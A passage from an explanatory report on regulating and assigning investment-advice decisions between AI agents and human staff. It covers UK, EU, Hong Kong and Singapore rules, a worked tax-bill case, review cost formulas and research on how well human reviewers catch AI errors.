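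Some of the examples include useful handovers to people. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm that kept a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot used to flag consumers who might need a human adviser. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes other firms that deployed their tools before setting up governance and had no clear route for escalating an issue or challenging a decision when risks emerged. In the tax-bill case, a comparable trigger for a handover might be a client who seems confused about why she owes the tax. The text doesn't require firms to adopt that particular trigger, but the duty to avoid foreseeable harm makes it risky to have none.

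### United Kingdom: delegated authority

A month later, on 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The Paypers reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and start to initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board had commissioned, made the same distinction. In a passage quoted by the law firm Freshfields (2026), it says AI matters more "when it moves from supporting action to taking action".

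The firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI agent, whether they built it or bought it. The FCA expects them to show that they understand the risks, the controls needed to manage those risks as they arise, and "the degree of autonomy those systems have", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator also wants agents to have clear limits, to protect consumers. None of these accounts describes a requirement that a person approve each of an agent's actions.

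The November page also covers the client's own agent, which US advice rules barely address. According to The Paypers, firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities accepting them would bring.

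Suppose the retired client's personal agent messages the firm to sell $180,000 of bonds and pay the tax office. The firm needs her consent, but the message doesn't prove that the agent acts for her or that she agreed to the sale. She may have told it to "sort out the tax bill" without thinking about bonds. The Mills Review recommends that consumers be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. But the UK does not yet define an agent's identity, so the firm has no standard way to check. The FCA plans to develop a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, execution and accountability with industry, other regulators and AI developers, but Mondaq notes that it has given no details.

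Speed makes consent harder still. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, on a paper by several UK regulators, describes "action bundling", in which an agent carries out at once a series of steps that a consumer would normally decide one by one. According to the regulators' paper, the consumer's consent may mean little in that case, and the organisation cannot use "my agent did it" as a defence. An agent that sells the bonds, transfers the cash and pays the bill on a single instruction merges the client's decision 8 with the firm's decision 9. A firm can keep the decisions separate by stopping after the proposed sale and asking the client again before the payment, although this makes the agent less convenient.

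Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what its agent does, not on how the supplier describes itself. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) gives the example of Muse, a personal agent that Meta has launched in the UK. Muse can renew car insurance and chase refunds but, unlike the US version, gives no personalised financial guidance. Meta says it will connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. General information is unregulated, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that this boundary may eventually need to move.

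An update can change which rules apply to a product. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that a new data source, a new action or less human oversight can change the legal analysis even if the product's purpose stays the same. For example, an assistant that explains household spending needs to be reassessed once it begins recommending loans. The risk is smaller for an advice firm that already holds the right licence, but a supplier's update could still turn a research tool into one that makes personal recommendations in the firm's name.

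So far, UK firms seem to use most of their AI agents in an advisory role. Legal 500 reports that in a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The respondents come from across financial services and do not represent the whole sector, so the survey is weak evidence about advice firms. Still, it suggests that firms are giving agents less authority than the law allows.

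### European Union: automated advice and automated decisions

Article 54(1) of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/565 covers investment advice and portfolio management that a firm provides "in whole or in part" through an automated or semi-automated system. The firm is responsible for assessing suitability, and using an electronic system does not reduce that responsibility. The article only assigns responsibility, but it is strong evidence against the claim that the law requires human sign-off, because a rule on who is responsible for wholly automated advice would be pointless if such advice were illegal.

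Data protection law comes closer to requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the client must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 22 combines a consent rule with a participation rule that takes effect after the decision, when the client asks.

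A firm cannot safely avoid the article by having an advisor approve everything. In the credit-score case described earlier, *OQ v Land Hessen* (which lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the credit agency), the court treated the score as a decision in itself because the lender relied on it heavily. The judges were worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency that had calculated the score, and the lender often could not supply one.

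In an advice firm, the equivalent of the score is the AI's recommendation. The advisor in the earlier example looks properly into one case in five and otherwise approves what the agent proposes. A court that followed SCHUFA could find that the agent's output was the decision, even though she signed every file. The comparison is imperfect, because a lender's refusal takes effect whatever the applicant thinks of it, while a client can reject a recommendation, which may therefore have no significant effect until the client agrees. A sale in a discretionary account is more likely to have such an effect, because nobody asks the client first. Even then, the firm could probably rely on the contract exception if the client can reach a person who is able to change the result.

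The UK inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant automated decisions in more cases, as long as the person affected can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The limits are tighter when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

The EU's AI Act contains a participation rule, but it does not cover investment advice. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, including by disregarding or stopping them. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not investment advice or portfolio management. A firm could still come under the rule through other software it uses. If the client in the tax-bill case considers borrowing against her portfolio, software that judges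 whether she is creditworthy would be on the list, even though software that recommends selling her bonds is not. The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, which applies to the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028.

### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong comes closest to making the popular claim true. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses investment firms there, issued a circular on generative AI language models in November 2024. The SFC classes using these models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk and expects firms to take extra precautions, including having a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. A chatbot that answered the client directly in decision 7 of the tax-bill case, what to tell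 the client, would have trouble meeting that expectation.

The SFC's guidelines for online platforms allow robo-advice and concentrate on how the firm designs, tests and supervises the algorithm. The SFC treats language models more strictly because they tend to state false things fluently, a weakness that a program choosing among fixed portfolios doesn't share. A reviewer carrying out the check could confirm that every figure in a recommendation is right and still pass advice that is wrong for the client, so firms have to meet their suitability duties separately.

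In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Under the draft, an institution would list its AI uses, rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it, and apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion. An agent that files meeting notes would need little supervision, and one that sells bonds would need much more. The draft would not require a human to review all investment advice. MAS guidelines from 2018 already provided for digital advisers with little or no human involvement.

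MAS is much more cautious about agents that act for customers. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned on 19 November 2026 that people should not give AI agents the logins to their financial accounts, because there are not yet enough safeguards to keep agents within their users' instructions. He also said that many institutions have not set terms or channels for agents to use, according to The Straits Times' *Pay for goods or bills with an AI agent?*. Whoever holds a login can usually do anything the customer can, which is the opposite of the bounded authority described in the Mills Review.

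Singapore's approach differs from Hong Kong's partly in giving firms less certainty but more room to match human review to the risk. A Hong Kong firm knows that a person should read the text before the client does, even when the text is trivial. A Singapore firm could skip that review on simple matters, but it would have to defend its own risk rating if the regulator disagreed.

### The tax-bill case under US rules

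The table applies the US rules to the ten decisions. "Fixed" means the rules settle the point, and "open" means they leave it to the firm. The account is non-discretionary unless otherwise noted. Responsibility is fixed in nearly every row, so the firm can't escape its duties by automating, but human participation is mostly open.

| Decision | Responsibility | Human participation | Client's consent |
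|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the records current? | Fixed: the firm needs a reasonable basis for relying on them | Open | Open |
| 2. What does she need, and by when? | Fixed: reasonable inquiry into her situation | Open | Open |
| 3. Which accounts should the search cover? | Partly fixed: the search has to support advice in her best interest | Open | Open, though only she can grant access to her outside savings |
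| 4. Which options reach the advisor, and in what order? | Partly fixed: the firm has to weigh reasonable alternatives | Open | Open |
| 5. Which option should the firm recommend? | Fixed: the firm answers, and at a brokerage so does an advisor who recommends | Open | Open |
| 6. Is it in her best interest? | Fixed: there has to be a reasonable basis for believing so | Open if software recommends in the firm's name; an advisor who recommends needs a basis of her own | Open |
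| 7. What should the firm tell her? | Fixed: material facts and conflicts of interest | Open | Open |
| 8. Does she consent? | Fixed: the firm may not trade beyond her authority | Open on the firm's side | Fixed: she decides, or has decided in advance if the account is discretionary |
| 9. Should the sale orders and the cash transfer go out? | Fixed: the firm has to stay within her authority and handle the orders properly | Open, except that a brokerage has to approve each discretionary order promptly in writing | Fixed: payments to others need separate authority, and an investment adviser buying her bonds for itself needs consent each time |
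| 10. Which later alerts should someone see, and which should close? | Fixed for an investment adviser with a continuing relationship; for a brokerage, only if it agreed to monitor | Open | Open, but any new trade returns to decision 8 |

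## Assigning each decision to AI or to a person

Where the law does not specify whether a person must take part in a decision, the firm has to choose. These decisions can be as different as filing a meeting note and sending $180,000 to a bank account.

### Five criteria

AI is better suited to a decision when people who know the facts would agree on the answer. Whether two account numbers match has one right answer, but good advisors could disagree about whether a retired client should sell bonds or borrow. When the answer is clear, the firm can also calculate the AI's error rate, which it can't do for a question on which its own advisors disagree.

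The size of the possible loss matters too, and it is often much smaller than the sum involved. If the firm sells $180,000 of the wrong bonds and buys them back the next morning, the client loses the trading costs, any rise in price and perhaps some tax.

Reversibility is a separate question, because a firm can easily undo some large mistakes but can't undo some small ones. The speed of detection also matters, since a firm can only reverse a mistake that somebody has noticed. Under US tax rules, a client who withdraws money from her IRA by mistake can usually put it back within 60 days and owe no tax on it. An advisor who spots the error in the second week can therefore usually save her the tax, but by the time an accountant finds it a year later, it is usually too late.

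The last criterion is whether one mistake would repeat across many clients. An advisor who misunderstands a tax rule harms some of her own clients, perhaps a few dozen families, while an AI agent set up with the same mistake applies it to every client it handles.

Official guidance uses parts of this list. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's agency for digital technology and media, relates the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. The criteria often conflict. In the tax-bill case, decision 9 (whether to release the orders and the cash) has one of the clearest right answers on the list, but a mistake would have one of the worst outcomes.

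### The AI Decision Matrix

MIT CISR's June 2026 briefing, *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, presents the AI Decision Matrix, whose two dimensions are ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity concerns how clearly the data determines the answer. Risk covers the consequences of a wrong decision and how hard that decision is to reverse. The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

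| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Recommended approach | One NZ example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Automate, while a person watches for patterns | An agent selects customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Automate within guardrails; people handle exceptions | Agents upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Let staff experiment with AI and judge the results | AI drafts campaign ideas |
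| Strategic | High | High | People lead and AI supplies analysis | An agent recommends how to manage power use in the network |

The second row is unusual because it recommends automation for some decisions where mistakes are serious. One NZ's leaders first set their tolerance for risk, including a rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. They then worked out which customer interactions an AI agent could handle and which needed a person. New agents start with small groups of customers. According to MIT CISR, agents now resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in the company's app.

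The briefing also divides each decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting includes everything from gathering information to carrying out the approved steps, and learning means monitoring results and improving the system. For routine decisions, people settle the framing in advance and automate acting and learning. For strategic decisions, senior people keep control of framing and learning, while AI supports acting.

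This division is useful to an advice firm because a person can hand over the work and still define the problem. An agent may search for the cheapest way to raise $180,000, but someone first has to decide whether "cheapest" is the right aim for a client who depends on her bonds for income. But "acting" is too broad to assign as a block, because it includes collecting information, generating options, recommending one and executing it (decisions 3, 4, 5 and 9 in the tax-bill case).

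The matrix also omits two of the five criteria, speed of detection and repetition across clients. Closing a portfolio alert would therefore probably count as routine, even though a rule that wrongly closes one alert may wrongly close hundreds more before anyone notices.

The matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviews show what firms do and how their executives explain it, but not that the approach works. The One NZ results are about speed and volume, such as a 60% cut in the time needed to select customers for a campaign. The briefing gives no error rates and draws partly on material that One NZ approved for publication. A firm can use the matrix to structure a discussion, but not as a tested method.

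### Grading the user's role, or the system's risk

Other schemes start from what the user does. Feng and colleagues consider the operator role, one of the five described earlier, well suited to high-stakes work that takes a lot of expertise. According to Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, they think the approver role suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, but users may lose interest and approve whatever they see.

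*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) applied the five roles to British retail finance. When the customer is the operator, AI might summarise the terms of a product. In the other four roles, in turn, AI might compare savings products with her, build a plan for switching accounts, prepare a transfer for her approval, and carry out actions within agreed limits while she monitors the results. Mills expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action is high in value or matters to the customer's outcome.

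The word "approver" means different things in two versions of the scale. For Feng and colleagues, the agent contacts the approver only in specified risky situations. In the executive summary of the Mills Review, an approver authorises the actions the AI has prepared. If a firm writes only "the advisor is the approver" in its policy, one department might let a $9,000 transfer go out without the advisor seeing it while another waits for a signature. IMDA's own four-level version is more specific, giving a payment above a predefined amount as one example of a critical step.

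Role scales describe an arrangement that has already been chosen. They don't help much with choosing one, because a term like "approver" doesn't indicate whether approval is worth having for a particular decision.

One way to assign decisions is by risk. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose three tiers. AI would decide alone on low-risk tasks such as data entry, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support human decisions when the risk is high. These tiers correspond closely to "AI acts", "AI advises" and reserved decisions. But the examples of high risk are surgical robots and autonomous weapons, so an advice firm has to work out for itself where a bond sale belongs. Liu and Xu add a useful condition, that the human's choice must actually change the outcome. An advisor has no real right to decide on a sale if the system sends the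 order even after the advisor rejects it.

The more detailed *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores a system from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how widely a failure would spread. A single 3 puts the system in the highest tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious risk. That rule is sound, but the framework's illustrative scores show a problem with rating whole systems. They put a decision support system, which only informs a person, in the highest tier because some of these systems use regulated data, while an agent that makes purchases and payments falls into the middle tier.

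This is partly because the payment agent received the lowest score for its authority to act, although the framework's rubric reserves the highest score for full authority to execute transactions. The framework acknowledges that scoring is subjective. Another problem is that nearly all of an advice firm's agents will read confidential client records, which would put them in the top tier. The tiers would then no longer distinguish an agent that files notes from one that sells bonds. A firm can use such a score to decide how carefully to vet a system before buying it, but it still has to assign the decisions one by one.

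### When a review is worth its cost

A reviewer's time costs money, and a simple formula shows when it is well spent. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody corrects the error, *d* the catch rate (the share of AI errors that a human reviewer finds and corrects) and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss in each case is *pL*. With a review, the errors that the reviewer misses still cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and the firm also pays *c*. The review reduces the expected loss by *pdL*, so it pays when

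*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the reviewer catches half of the errors, and a review costs $25 (ten minutes at $150 an hour). The firm should then review any decision where a mistake could cost more than $5,000, because 0.01 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $25.

In the earlier example, using the IRA when the taxable account would have worked cost the client about $57,000 in tax. At these invented rates, reviewing that choice is worth $285, far more than the review costs. Reviewing where an agent files a meeting note is worth 25 cents if a misfiled note wastes $50 of someone's time.

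The threshold is very sensitive to the two rates:

| Error probability | Catch rate | A $25 review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | $1,000 |
| 1% | 50% | $5,000 |
| 1% | 10% | $25,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | $50,000 |

The threshold rises as the AI becomes more accurate, which is good for the firm. Less attentive reviewers also raise it, because the firm is then paying for reviews that catch few errors. Firms rarely know what share of errors their reviewers catch, and the next section examines the evidence on this.

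The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. If the AI's error rate is 1%, 99 of every 100 recommendations are sound, so a reviewer has many more chances to spoil a good recommendation than to correct a bad one. If she catches half of the AI's errors but wrongly changes one in every 200 sound recommendations, her mistakes cancel almost all of the benefit, assuming they do as much harm as the AI's. A firm should therefore look at both how often reviewers overrule the AI and how those cases turn out.

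### Where the formula fails

The formula uses average losses, so it can mislead a firm about rare, ruinous ones. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $40 million loss. If a review catches the fault half the time, it is worth $20, which is $5 less than it costs, so a firm following the formula would skip it. But a firm with 40 advisors might not survive a $40 million loss, even with the money it had saved on reviews.

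The firm also couldn't know that the chance was one in a million. If it checks 3,000 cases and finds no such error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, the same review would be worth $20,000. When losses could be this large, a firm should limit what an agent can do, however small the estimated probability, for example by capping the total it can move in a day.

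Some duties also can't sensibly be given a monetary value. Suppose an agent sells the client's bonds without her consent and their price falls the next day. She is better off, so the measured loss is negative, but the firm has traded without authority. Under the formula, the firm would have no reason to review such sales. The firm therefore has to apply legal limits like this first and use the formula only for the remaining choices. One NZ similarly treated its pricing rule as a fixed constraint that it would not relax to gain speed.

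Faults that repeat across clients cause a third failure. Suppose the firm manages 4,000 accounts, and a wrong tax setting would cost each client $300. Reviewing a single account is worth $1.50, which is always less than the review costs. If errors occurred independently in 1% of accounts, about 40 clients would lose a total of $12,000. But if all the accounts share one setting, an error affects every client, so the firm has a 1% chance of a $1.2 million loss and a 99% chance of no loss. This is much more dangerous, even though the average loss is still $12,000.

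The firm should review the setting once, before the agent uses it. If a thorough test costs $2,500 and has a 50% chance of finding the fault, it is worth $6,000. The firm could also have people check ten of the first accounts, for $250. If each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. Their chances are probably not independent, though, because a plausible-looking tax figure can fool all ten for the same reason.

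Early detection limits the damage. If the agent handles 200 accounts a day and someone finds the fault after three days, clients lose $180,000 instead of $1.2 million. A firm can therefore make an agent safer by slowing it down, even if nobody reviews individual cases.

### Guardrails, or a person every time

People in the industry disagree most about decisions where the right answer is clear but mistakes have serious consequences. MIT CISR would automate many of them within guardrails. Lisa Salvi, who heads business consulting and education at Schwab Advisor Services, would have a person involved in every use of AI. *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026) quotes her advice to firms: "Always have that human in the loop." She also generally advises against starting with client data, and tells firms to find out early whether an agent can read, write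 or delete it. She thinks marketing content, for which almost half of advisors already use AI, is a safer place to start.

The best argument for guardrails is that they apply every time. Software can check the bank details on the 500th transfer of the month against the client's verified record exactly as it did on the first, while a person might be tired or in a hurry. One NZ concluded that having a human respond to every question would slow its service without necessarily improving the results. IMDA likewise considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model. Unnecessary reviews also leave people less time for difficult cases.

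One argument for involving a person every time is that a firm has no reliable error rate when it first uses an agent, so it can't apply the formula with confidence. Guardrails also cover only the problems that somebody anticipated. A rule about bank details or account limits wouldn't account for the client's promise to give her daughter $60,000 in May, but an advisor who was at the meeting might remember it. The firm can also lose the client's trust after a mistake. This loss is Salvi's main concern and is hard to include in *L*. Feng and colleagues point out that, over the longer term, people who stay closely involved in a task also keep developing the skills it requires.

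Neither rule works in every case. Salvi's rule, taken literally, would require someone to spend ten minutes checking that a meeting note is in the right folder. MIT CISR's evidence comes largely from a phone company, whose typical mistakes are easier to fix than an advice firm's. A phone company can reverse a wrong plan upgrade and refund the difference, but an advice firm may never recover a misdirected transfer.

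The two positions are closer on how to begin. Salvi is cautious partly because it is "still early", and MIT CISR notes that many companies keep people closely involved while they gain confidence in their agents. At an advice firm, a person should therefore approve anything that affects a client's money or is sent to the client until the firm has measured the agent's errors on that decision. After that, automation within guardrails is the better choice if software can check the answer and the firm can still reverse a mistake when it finds one, but a low error rate is not enough without both conditions.

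### What people say they want to keep

Clients may have their own views about what an AI should do for them. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The study covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

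People disagreed more about how much AI should do in personal finance than in most other areas. In 17.0% of responses they wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 18.7% they wanted it to do none of it. Both shares were among the three highest in the study. Average demand for automation was higher in travel and communication and lowest in mental health. A firm that picks one level of automation for all its clients will therefore probably disappoint many of them.

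The researchers conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of a task and a person keeps oversight or the final decision. They distinguish four things that a single automation score would combine: how much of the work the AI does, how closely the person collaborates with it, how far the AI leads, and who has authority over consequential steps. In the tax-bill case, the client might be happy for software to find the bonds, prepare the sale and follow up on the paperwork, but still want to be asked before any money leaves her account.

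The survey supports that conclusion less firmly than the phrase suggests. When Wheeler and colleagues asked people who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or the final say. Two-thirds asked for help or collaboration, and almost half asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The question didn't ask about approval, so some people may have taken it for granted. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, people who trusted the AI more also wanted more automation, whereas concern about privacy made no measurable difference.

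The results apply only loosely to investment advice. The five finance tasks were analysing financial reports, combining information from several accounts, managing subscriptions, budgeting and managing credit, and nobody had to hand over real money. About 90% of the participants were under 55, so the survey provides little evidence about retired clients. In the UK, Mills reports that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions for them, and that demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments. The decisions people most want help with may be the ones where mistakes are most expensive, so a firm shouldn't treat a client's enthusiasm as evidence that automation is safe. It can ask each client how she wants to be involved and add approvals for those who want them, but its own minimum should stay the same for everyone.

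### The tax-bill case, assigned

The assignments below are for a firm that has only recently begun to use agents. As before, the client's account is non-discretionary.

| Decision | Assignment | What the AI does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the records current? | AI advises | Flags old, missing or conflicting facts | Software can check dates, but the client may know something that nobody recorded, and every later step depends on it |
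| 2. What does she need, and by when? | AI advises | Adds up the tax bill and other known spending | The sum is clear, but only she can confirm her plans |
| 3. Which accounts should the search cover? | AI acts | Searches every account on record and lists any it could not reach | The rule leaves little to judge, and the list exposes gaps at once |
| 4. Which options reach the advisor, and in what order? | AI advises | Proposes a shortlist and shows what it left out, and why | Nobody would notice a missing option |
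| 5. Which option should the firm recommend? | AI advises | Compares costs, taxes and risks, and suggests one | There are several defensible answers |
| 6. Is it in her best interest? | Reserved for the advisor | Assembles the facts and the alternatives | The answer depends on her whole situation, and the advisor needs a basis of her own |
| 7. What should the firm tell her? | AI advises | Drafts the explanation | The advisor can judge what this client will understand |
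| 8. Does she consent? | Reserved for the client | Sends the request and records her answer | The money is hers |
| 9. Should the sale orders and the cash transfer go out? | Reserved for a named member of staff | Prepares the orders and checks them against the records | A wrong transfer may be permanent |
| 10. Which later alerts should someone see, and which should close? | AI advises, to begin with | Sorts the alerts and proposes which to close | A wrongly closed alert stays hidden, and one bad rule affects many clients |

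Decision 3 is the only one here that the AI may make alone, despite the possible $57,000 mistake, because the firm has simplified the decision. The agent has to search every account and report any failed connection, which leaves it almost nothing to choose. If it could pick the "relevant" accounts, it would be making a judgment that nobody sees. A named person still has to approve the rule, since it applies to every client, and the advisor has to ask about savings held elsewhere. Firms can often simplify other decisions too, by narrowing the question until it has a clear answer.

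The same advisor makes decisions 5 and 6, but she may accept the agent's comparison of two bond funds only in decision 5. If time is short, she should spend it on decision 6.

Assigning decision 9 to a person goes against MIT CISR's general advice. The matrix would class it as consequential, with a clear answer and costly errors, and so as a candidate for automation within guardrails. It is still reserved for a person because a cash transfer is hard to reverse. At the rates used earlier, a review that could prevent a $180,000 loss is worth $900. Checking the transfer against the client's file also won't reveal fraud if a fraudster has already changed the bank details there. The person who releases the cash should therefore confirm the details independently, for example by calling the client on a number the firm has used before.

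If the firm splits decision 9 into two rows, the bond sale could move to "AI acts" well before the transfer does. The client would already have agreed to sell those particular bonds, software can check the order against her consent, and the firm can buy the bonds back if something goes wrong.

For decision 10, the firm should at first have a person confirm each alert the agent proposes to close. Most alerts are harmless, but missing one can be expensive. After the sale, for example, the client has about $108,000 more in her other, probably riskier, investments than her 60% target allows. If those investments fell by 20%, she would lose about $21,600 on the excess. Reading a proposed closure takes perhaps two minutes, or $5, so at the same error and catch rates the review is worth its cost whenever a missed alert could cost more than $1,000. The firm should also record each disagreement. It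 can later let the agent close the kinds of alert on which that record is good, such as a cash balance that is low for one day because a scheduled payment has gone out.

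## How well human approval catches errors, and how to design it

In the assignments above, someone at the firm has the last word on eight of the ten decisions in the tax-bill case. This protects the client only if that person notices when the AI is wrong. Experiments suggest that reviewers are fairly good at spotting a wrong digit but poor at spotting an answer that looks right yet breaks a rule. They also sometimes reject correct AI output.

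### What reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers in the US check figures taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, so they knew which were wrong and why.

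The participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that were wrong under the definitions they had to apply, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. They spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds), so a firm can't assume that reviewers slow down when a figure is wrong.

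In an advice firm, comparing bank details before a transfer (decision 9) is like looking for a wrong digit. Judging whether a sale is in the client's best interest (decision 6) is more like applying the definitions, because a recommendation can be wrong even when every number in it is correct. The participants were crowdworkers paid about £2 for the task, not advisors, so the exact rates won't carry over to advice firms, but the gap between the two kinds of error probably will.

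Professionals can also follow bad advice, even after a warning. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had help from either a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality or a biased one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the biased one might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. However, only a few euros were at stake, and the applicants were strangers described by six characteristics.

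*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where specialists did something close to their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. An advisor reviewing a plan for her own client may therefore do better than the experiments with online workers suggest.

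AI can also help people check documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who hasn't responded to the claim. Reviewers decided whether the creditor's papers met each legal requirement. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25% less time per requirement. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. An assistant that finds the client's verified bank details and cites their source could help with decision 9 in the same way.

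*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) is the study with the setting closest to an advice firm. Yang, Bauer and colleagues trained a model to advise on investments in personal loans, and gave bankers at one of Germany's largest savings banks the final say over its advice. The bankers significantly changed the kind of advice given, but its average quality did not fall.

The researchers then gave customers at the bank's branches money to invest. Customers followed the advice more closely when it came from a banker and the AI together than when it came from the AI alone, especially on riskier loans, and they earned more as a result. But an online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement worked mainly through emotional trust, and the researchers found no evidence that people followed the advice because they thought it was better. An advisor's approval can therefore make a client more willing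 to act on a recommendation, whether good or bad, even if the advisor hasn't checked it. This increases the potential harm from a bad recommendation.

### When overriding makes things worse

Until recently, the usual reference was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. The German bank's experience shows that the loss can be avoided.

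Reviewers can also spoil good output. In one of the tables that Beck and colleagues used, the AI's figure was correct, but only 21% of participants accepted it. To recognise that it was correct, they had to know two ways to measure emissions from purchased electricity. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, some people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and the fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. An advisor who prefers familiar funds could undo a sound recommendation in a similar way.

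Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may help them catch errors, but it may also lead them to reject more correct work. Beck and colleagues found that participants with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With an AI that is rarely wrong, the extra rejections could easily outweigh the extra errors caught.

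The participants in Italy and Germany asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. A firm could list acceptable reasons, such as a fact missing from the client's file, a mistake in a calculation or a conflict with the client's instructions. An advisor who simply prefers another fund should have to explain why it would be better for this client.

### Why approval becomes a formality

The most obvious reason human approval misses errors is the volume of requests. Suppose a supervisor receives three requests a day from each of the firm's 40 advisors. At two minutes each, the 120 approvals take four hours a day. If she has only one hour, she can give each request 30 seconds, which is enough to read the amount and the client's name but probably not to find out whether the sale makes sense.

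Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. A supervisor who reviews 120 requests a day from an AI with a 1% error rate will see about one error a day, so she may come to expect the next request to be fine.

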